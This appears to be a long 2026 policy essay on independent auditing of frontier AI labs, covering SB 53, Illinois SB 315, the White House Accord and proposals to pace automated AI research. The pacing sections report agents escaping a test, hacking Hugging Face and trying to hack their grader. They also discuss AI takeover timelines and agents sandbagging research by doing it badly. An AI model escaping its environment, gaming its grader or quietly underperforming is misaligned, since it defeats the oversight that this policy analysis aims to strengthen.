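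An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. Ball thinks legislators were probably right to drop the audits, because the drafts didn't specify who would do them or how the auditors would stay independent. He expects independent verification to be needed within a year or two, so audits starting in 2030 would also have come late.

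### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Ball's example of the verification gap is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the company's first release since SB 53's transparency rules took effect. Within 24 hours, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged on X that OpenAI had broken the law and "could owe millions in fines". SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a fine that large would require several violations.

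The disagreement is about when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires them for models with High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, and the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

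OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, a lab needs the safeguards only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

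If High cyber risk is enough on its own, OpenAI needed the safeguards however autonomous the model was. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, took this view and said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. If OpenAI's reading is right, the answer depends on how autonomous the model was, which the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. METR estimated a time horizon of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on how long counts as "extended".

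OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company should have put the condition in the framework before the release. SB 53 lets a lab change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so clarifying the rule would have taken little effort. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

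The ambiguity may not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for a lab that breaks its own framework. A court might still accept a reasonable reading of an unclear rule.

Ball declined to judge the merits because he had advised on a report about SB 53. This was probably *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer that lists Ball in its advisory group. The report says that California will still need to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI fully automating AI research. Ball thought the arguments about the law on the internet were enough to show that no trusted institution existed to resolve the question. An independent verifier could have found out which safeguards OpenAI was using and examined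 the evidence on autonomy, but a court might still have had to decide what an ambiguous rule meant.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The department also says it is monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law, so it could still take up the February complaint.

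By then the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said that it was confident it complied, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

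The complaint about missing tiers is easier to check than the one from February, because OpenAI had promised a specific assessment and anyone can look for the results in its system cards. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether OpenAI has put a safeguard in place internally.

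## Ball's proposal for independent verification

Ball proposes independent verification organisations, private bodies whose experts would go into each lab and check whether it keeps its own promises on safety and security. Several versions of the idea have since become law or company policy, though none matches his design.

### What the verifiers would do

In Hyperdimensional, Ball gives these bodies several jobs, mainly to compare a lab's public claims with its practices and report the findings both publicly and privately. If a lab had promised that a person would approve every change an AI agent makes to a training run, a verifier could read the logs, interview engineers and look for changes that nobody approved. Because the verifier wouldn't need to decide whether human approval is the best safeguard, Ball can support verification while opposing government safety standards.

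Verifiers would also help the industry turn good practice into technical standards, for example on the security of agents. They would report to the government on how automated research affects jobs, national security, the way companies are organised and competition between AI firms. Ball includes jobs because he thinks the labs will be the first companies to use agents that could plausibly replace staff on a large scale. These questions concern the whole country, so he wants federal agencies, not states, to oversee the verifiers.

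Ball wants the verifiers to be private because governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy and use technology. He also doubts that any organisation could do all this work without relying heavily on AI, which should help keep the price down. But a verifier would probably have to rent its AI from one of the labs it was checking.

Some of these jobs conflict. Lab staff will probably speak more freely to someone who only checks whether the lab keeps its promises than to someone who also briefs national-security officials. A verifier that helped write a standard has a reason to conclude that the standard works. Accountants had a similar problem until 1973, when an independent board took over writing accounting rules from a committee of their professional association.

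Ball suggests several ways to create verifiers. A lab could sign a contract with a nonprofit or a company. An insurer could cover some kinds of legal liability only if the lab passed verification. Or Congress could pass a law, which Ball says would raise political, legal and constitutional questions that he doesn't try to answer. The choice matters more than he admits, because federal agencies would probably need a law to gain real power over the verifiers. Under a private contract, a lab that disliked the findings could decline to renew the contract.

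Ball left open whether verifiers should study only automated research or cover other risks too. He called settling such questions one of his top priorities for the year and expected to share a more specific plan "soon". It is unclear whether he published that plan before he joined OpenAI in July. Two proposals with his name on them are more detailed, but both predate the essay.

### Where the idea comes from

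Ball builds on the work of Gillian Hadfield, who calls her version "regulatory markets". LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises it as a system in which AI developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, which governments license and hold accountable. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI safety in a 2019 paper.

In such a market for self-driving cars, for example, a government would decide how many crashes per million miles to accept, license several private regulators and require every carmaker to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the target. If one regulator's clients' cars crashed too often, the government would take away its licence.

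This works because crashes happen often enough to be counted. The catastrophes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act describe may never happen, so a government could not use them to tell a good verifier from a lucky one. It would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires some of the expertise that Ball thinks governments lack.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies under government oversight would certify labs that chose to take part. In return, those labs would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

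That reward fits awkwardly with the insurance idea in the 2026 essay, because a lab protected from lawsuits has less reason to buy liability insurance. The two could still work together for harms that don't involve customers. If a research agent escaped from a lab and damaged another company's computers, the 2025 protection would not apply, and the lab might well want insurance.

The other detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), which lists Ball among its many authors and came out a month before his essay. It defines auditing as using secure access to private information to check a lab's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would include models that a lab uses only internally. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest involves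 a limited review of particular systems. At the highest, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive them.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, the institute that Ball advises. AVERI studies how to audit frontier labs and campaigns for all of them to be audited. Fathom, the nonprofit with which Ball was affiliated, promotes a version of independent verification closer to Hadfield's. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set standards for outcomes, licensed private organisations would compete to check whether AI systems met them, and developers would opt in to gain public trust and "legal clarity".

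The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the startup in which Ball owned shares, has written a standard for AI agents, arranges tests against it and offers insurance for agents that pass. An insurer can therefore make verification a condition of cover. The company's market is mostly businesses that sell or use agents, whose typical losses come from problems such as a leaked customer file or a wrong answer, while a frontier lab's worst risks are much larger and harder to price.

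### What financial auditing has that AI lacks

Ball argues for verification mainly by analogy. He imagines a law that requires Walmart to publish its income, in a country with no auditors. Investors would have a figure but no way to know whether it was accurate. He thinks state laws have left the public in this position with the labs' safety plans.

American financial auditing divides the work between several organisations:

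- **The Financial Accounting Standards Board**, a private nonprofit, writes the accounting rules. They determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue.
- **Accounting firms**, which companies hire and pay, test the accounts and give an opinion on whether they follow the rules.
- **The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board**, a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, writes the rules for conducting audits and inspects the firms that do them.
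- **The Securities and Exchange Commission**, a federal agency, oversees both boards.

Ball describes all of these except the board that inspects the auditors. He says AI verification would almost certainly not copy accounting exactly. But the differences affect how much trust his verifiers could earn.

Frontier AI has no shared set of rules like those in accounting. Ball avoids this problem by having verifiers check each lab against its own promises, which would let them start immediately. But passing would mean something different at every lab. An investor can compare Walmart's audited profit with Target's because both follow the same rules, but a reader could not compare two labs' results if one lab had promised strict limits on its research agents and the other had promised to "consider" some.

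AI also changes faster than company accounts do. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If labs release noticeably better models every one to two months, as Ball thought they might, a yearly audit would cover six to 12 models. The auditor might well find a broken promise months after the lab had replaced the model.

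Few people are qualified to do the work, too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier AI at scale. It suggests pairing organisations with different strengths, such as RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that industry demand is still weak, and that venture capitalists hesitate to invest without evidence that the market can grow. A law requiring audits would create demand, but auditors would still need time to gain experience.

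Some of the existing experts also face political suspicion. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI risk. A competent verifier could therefore still fail to produce the shared trust that Ball wants.

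Secrecy is a less obvious difference, because financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private. Investors accept an auditor's short opinion because it has a standard meaning and because inspectors can demand the working papers behind it. METR's assessment at Anthropic had no standard meaning, and no inspector had the power to examine the redacted evidence on the public's behalf.

Unlike a ledger, an AI model can also behave differently when someone is testing it. False accounts tend to come out eventually, when a company runs out of cash, but a lab could ignore its safety plan for years without anything going wrong. The public would therefore have few chances to learn whether the lab's verifier was any good.

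LawAI reports that Ball has compared private governance to bank supervision. The comparison supports more government involvement than he proposes. Banks have private auditors, but government examiners also inspect their loans and controls, because a bank's failure can hurt people who never did business with it. An accident at a frontier lab can also hurt people who never did business with the lab.

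### What Enron's auditor did

Ball admits that verifiers could become too close to the industry and lower their standards. A famous example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. It approved the accounts of Enron, a Texas energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits for years before going bankrupt in December 2001.

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an Andersen accountant, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained.

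Oversight by other accountants did not prevent this. The profession mostly regulated itself, with the large firms reviewing one another's quality controls. Deloitte had recently reviewed and passed Andersen's. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its clients and staff.

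Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the oversight board that inspects auditors and barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand it over to someone else after five years. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them.

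The company still pays its auditor, and inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, they judged that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They deliberately choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is presumably lower.

Ball calls audits a "civilizational accomplishment", and he could reasonably cite Sarbanes-Oxley as evidence that an audit system can repair itself. But that repair came after investors had lost billions, and it largely gave the government power over private auditors. A comparable failure in AI might not leave time for repairs. The Enron case is therefore a good reason to decide, before the first scandal, who will inspect the verifiers.

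Independent evaluators have already proposed rules that would address much of what went wrong at Andersen. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should control what they publish and disclose the terms of their access. It also says that no frontier company should own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find.

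Those conditions deal with money, but a lab can also pressure a verifier by controlling access. METR took no fee from Anthropic and still had to worry about losing access. A statute could solve this by giving verifiers a right of access, as long as labs couldn't respond by switching to a friendlier verifier. LawAI criticises the family of proposals that includes Ball's and Fathom's because developers would choose their own verifiers. Competition could then reward whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy.

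### Insurance as a way to keep verifiers honest

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that is too lenient with a lab loses its own money when something goes wrong, while a lenient verifier may lose only its reputation. Ball's insurance option would create some of the same incentive, since the insurer would want the verifier to be strict.

However, an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. If a policy covers up to $500 million, the insurer pays the same after an accident that causes $1 billion in damage as after one that causes $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Courts may also find that a lab isn't liable, in which case the insurer pays little even if many people are hurt.

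Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because nobody has records of damage from automated AI research comparable to the millions of past accidents that car insurers use. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as those from agents that hack other companies' systems, than to the catastrophes that the state laws address.

### Costs, lobbying and box-checking

Ball worries that verification could keep new companies out of the industry. He puts the average fee for a financial audit at under 0.10% of a public company's revenue, a figure he got from OpenAI's Codex and checked roughly with Google searches. For a lab with $500 million in revenue, that would be under $500,000 a year. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, which would cost $165,000 at $150 an hour. A useful check could therefore fit within that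 $500,000, although METR studied only one question.

Fixed costs burden small companies more than the average indicates. After Sarbanes-Oxley required public companies to pay auditors to check their internal controls, small companies complained so much that Congress permanently exempted the smallest in 2010. State AI laws avoid this problem with their $500 million revenue threshold.

The revenue threshold protects new entrants, but it could also exempt a company that automates its AI research without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product. A threshold based on spending on computing power would probably work better.

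Labs that operate in several jurisdictions could also face several audits. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing state bills with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests using one set of documents for all of them. The European code already calls for outside model evaluations and security reviews, so a lab could prepare that material once and add whatever each state required.

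Ball also fears that verifiers will join established labs in lobbying for rules that discourage newcomers. Verifiers have reason to want more regulation because mandatory checks bring them customers. After the White House announced a voluntary accord on AI safety in September, executives of two audit firms called for rules on who could do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

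Both firms would gain from such rules. Their argument is also reasonable, because without any requirements a lab could hire almost anyone and call the result an audit. But the rules could favour firms experienced in ordinary corporate compliance over small groups that know how to test a frontier model.

A government that depended on only two or three qualified AI verifiers would find it hard to withdraw a licence from one of them. Prosecutors faced a similar difficulty after the collapse of Andersen reduced the five big accounting firms to four. When they caught one of the four, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005, partly because they feared losing another firm.

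Box-checking is probably the most likely of the failures Ball lists. Enron shows how it can happen even with detailed rules. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could keep the debts of certain partnerships out of its accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of each partnership's capital. Enron set up partnerships to meet that threshold, whether or not the outsiders bore any real risk.

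A verifier could make the same mistake by confirming that a lab has a system for monitoring its agents, without trying to get past it. Checking labs only against their own promises makes this easier, since a lab can promise a monitoring system without saying how well it works. In its August blueprint, the advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes a remedy that Ball rejects. ARI wants minimum federal standards that define what an adequate safety framework contains, followed by independent checks against them.

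A compromise would be to let labs choose their safeguards but require every promise to be testable. Instead of saying "We monitor agents," a lab would have to say something like "Our monitor catches 95% of staged sabotage attempts," which a verifier could check by running the attempts itself.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Anthropic's state policy chief said in a statement published by Illinois Senate Democrats that the company was the first lab to support the bill.

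The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the earliest date for the audits. That is 18 months after the governor signed the law and just inside the two years within which Ball expected verification to become necessary.

Ball had called the audit clauses in early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act "thin sketches", partly because they didn't settle what qualifications auditors needed or who would assess them. Illinois went further and set detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek fines, which match New York's.

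The law is weaker on standards. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have a rulebook with almost that name, but frontier AI auditors don't, so the first auditors will have to decide what is generally accepted. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies follow the standards they set for themselves, which is also Ball's main test.

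A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would also require outside audits, and supporters have presented Fathom's model to legislators in Minnesota. In his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball described states as laboratories and welcomed the spread of independent verification organisations. He had argued for federal oversight in February, but a state that tries audits early could still show Congress what works.

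### Federal drafts and a licence for verifiers

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to the federal oversight Ball wanted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June. Fathom reports that under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with labs on testing, would license independent verification organisations. These organisations would continuously oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk, which suits a fast-changing technology better than a yearly audit.

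Anthropic's preferred bill would give the government less control over evaluators. Politico published the confidential draft in October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Without a licence requirement, small expert groups could start work quickly, but it would remain unclear who would assess the auditors, a question Ball raised about the early state drafts.

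*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about setting up their own organisation to test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. It has more power than Ball's verifiers would. But a body that only tested models before deployment would miss research agents that a lab never releases, which are the main subject of Ball's essay.

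### Anthropic's evaluators and the White House Accord

Some labs have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, the consulting firm. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

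Accenture is an odd choice in light of Enron. Under its earlier name, Andersen Consulting, it happens to have been the sister firm of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, until the two separated in 2000. It also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to businesses, which seems to conflict with the evaluators' rule against other significant business with the labs they evaluate. None of this shows that Accenture would soften its findings, but Sarbanes-Oxley restricted this kind of business relationship for financial auditors.

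The broadest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks the controls, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

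This looks a lot like the system inside a public company after Sarbanes-Oxley, but without the inspectors. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

| | Who pays | Who oversees the verifier | What it checks | What the public sees |
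|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's design | Probably the lab | Federal agencies | Whether the lab keeps its own promises | Some of the findings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | The state attorney general enforces the law | Whether the lab follows its framework | An audit report |
| METR's work at Anthropic | METR took no fee for its autumn assessment | No outside body | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | METR's conclusions, with some evidence redacted in the autumn |
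| White House Accord | The company | A committee of the company's own board | Whether safety controls work | No required report |

The accord's test is stronger than Ball's in one way, because an auditor who asks whether controls work can criticise a lab for ineffective controls even if the lab has kept its promises. But the auditor answers to the company, and the public may never learn the result.

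Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, which could be useful if the companies let them criticise the drafts. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

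The government task force that agreed on the dates may propose something firmer. The administration created it in early October, when The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026) said the task force would report within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February.

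## Whether verification is enough: proposals to slow automated research

Ball predicted in Part I that AI progress could speed up dramatically without most of the public or policymakers noticing. By the autumn of 2026, the labs' own leaders were warning about such a speedup. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter asking the government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. "Pacing" has become the usual word for slowing AI development on purpose.

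Ball may still have been right that people notice little of how fast the models are improving, since the alarm seems to have come largely from a hacking incident and from what the labs said about themselves. But the debate tests whether his modest remedy in Part II is enough. His verifiers would report whether a lab follows its own safety plan, but they would have no power to make it wait.

### The case for slowing down

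In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

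In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures.

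Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs spend the time on alignment.

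OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar appeal a few days earlier in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. Kahn reports that Pachocki hoped labs would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. On the same day, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It admitted that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and it had no target date for working that out.

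Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went further in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was "moderately bearish" about the short term a year ago, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

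These warnings point to two weaknesses in Ball's remedy. One is that a lab can follow a bad plan perfectly. Suppose a lab promises that a person will approve every change its agents make to a training run. If the agents propose thousands of changes a day, a verifier might find an approval for each one even though nobody had time to read the changes. The journalist Kelsey Piper's September essay in The Argument is titled *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*. If that title is accurate, checking that labs follow their plans offers little protection.

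The other weakness is timing. The country's first compulsory audits, in Illinois, can't begin until January 2028, and Christiano's 6 to 12 months will have run out by then.

Verification is still useful despite both points, because pacing can't work without it. A lab that slows down needs to know that its competitors are doing the same. Lawfare quotes one market-leading company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". For the same reason, the first of Amodei's three steps is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. His second step is coordination among labs in democratic countries, and his third is an international agreement. Ball's verifiers could therefore be the start of a pacing system, but they would need to check labs against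 something stricter than each lab's own promises.

### Reasons to do less

Fist and Khan take the risks seriously but don't think the evidence justifies slowing down yet. They read the open letter as claiming that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They find the risks plausible, including engineered viruses, loss of control, and a single company keeping far better models than anyone else has. They are less sure about the timing and cite a METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

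That forecast may be too slow. It assumes that the length of tasks models can complete will keep doubling every seven months, but METR's November update found a doubling time of 3.6 months. However, Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no recent acceleration as of August.

They recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated, such as requiring more openness about automated research, hiring experts into government and developing technology to verify compliance with an agreement. The second part of their analysis contains 23 such policies. If slowing down becomes necessary, they want the government to limit only the specific research activities that pose severe risks. Labs would then move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI through the economy, so innovation as a whole need not slow.

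Chips can move between these uses fairly easily, since the same hardware can serve customers or run safety experiments. Moving people is harder, because an expert in training language models may not be much use in a biology laboratory.

A threshold set in advance could also help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who thinks chip shortages will prevent an intelligence explosion gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if an explosion begins. Without a plan, frightened politicians might do something crude. Fist and Khan's example is a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also stop people from using AI for other work.

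### Whether AI would want to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib offers a very different reason for calm. He doubts that AI would choose to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI would threaten its less capable predecessor just as it would threaten people. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors and doesn't assume that AI has feelings.

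Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the hardware the original runs on. Copying the original's goal into its successor doesn't necessarily help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they become rivals for the same materials. The original would have to solve the alignment problem first, and Salib thinks this is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

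Much then depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. Salib thinks AI will probably recognise the danger before it can align a successor, so a rational system would hold off on improving itself. AI systems would also have to restrain one another to avoid an arms race, and he cites research suggesting that they could cooperate more easily than people do. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

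The last condition is the main difficulty in applying his argument to the labs, because people there, not the agents helping them, decide to train the next model. The agents could slow progress only by refusing the work, which would be easy to see, or by doing it badly, which might look like an ordinary mistake. If Salib is right about what agents would prefer, labs have another reason to monitor the agents closely. He wrote the paper two years before the current debate and didn't offer it as an argument against careful regulation.

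### Foreign rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

How long the American labs can slow down without being overtaken depends on their lead. In the news roundup *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, Wissner-Gross (2026) puts open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones and cites an outside estimate that China won't catch up with one of Anthropic's internal models until late 2027. A delay of a few weeks would use up only part of that lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants could use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or chip export controls held its labs back.

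An agreement with China would be much harder to verify than one between American labs. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, or the two countries would need technology that could detect a secret training run from outside. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States invests in such technology now, before deciding whether it wants an agreement. Fist and Khan recommend the same. They also want to extend America's lead. A reader said this would seem to require more of the frontier research that pacing is supposed to restrain. Export controls would avoid that conflict by extending the lead through slowing rivals down.

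### The antitrust problem

A lab may slow down alone, and Congress could order every lab to slow down, but a private agreement between labs to slow down could be illegal. American law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a court might treat an agreement to improve products more slowly the same way. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. A Lawfare contributor had argued in March that legal uncertainty was already discouraging labs from working together on safety.

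In his June interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball was interested in a "no-action letter" from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law. In such a letter, an agency's staff say they don't intend to recommend action against a particular arrangement. A letter would be quicker than a new law and could be limited to a narrowly defined slowdown. But it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so cautious company lawyers might still want a law.

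The law treats such agreements with suspicion for good reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. An agreement that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader more than its challengers. Ball, too, warned that companies could present anti-competitive moves as safety measures, which would undermine the case for coordination. His example was Anthropic's decision to degrade some of its Fable model's output as a safeguard.

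Independent verifiers could reduce this problem. Labs that had to tell one another about their computing power and research plans could easily use the information to coordinate their business too. A verifier could instead collect these reports and tell each lab whether the others were keeping to the agreement, without passing on the details. This would be a useful job for the bodies Ball proposed, though he didn't include it in Part II.

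### What pacing would restrict

A rule to slow automated research could apply at several points, and some are much easier to check than others:

| What the rule limits | How a verifier could check | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of new models | Watch what the lab sells | Keep using the model internally |
| Computing power for experiments | Read the logs that assign jobs to chips | Label the experiments as safety work |
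| Share of research that agents do | Compare agent logs with staff hours | Have people approve work they haven't read |
| Computing power for each training run | Add up the chips and hours | Find methods that need less computing power |

A limit on release is the easiest to check but does the least to slow automated research, which happens inside the lab. Limits on experiments or agents target that research directly but require more judgement. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to restrict work on better monitoring software, which may make agents both safer and more useful for research. A cap on agent hours would become weaker as agents improved, because each hour would produce more work.

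Limits on training runs are already going out of date. According to Wissner-Gross, Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations and therefore wants rules to begin at 10^25. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their threshold at 10^26, so if Anthropic's figures cover all the training that the laws count, most of those models fall outside the legal definition despite being among the best in the world. Ball, who distrusts technical standards written into law, could fairly cite this as an example.

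### A limit based on how well models predict text

In November, Pachocki suggested measuring models by their pretraining loss instead. He used a version called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

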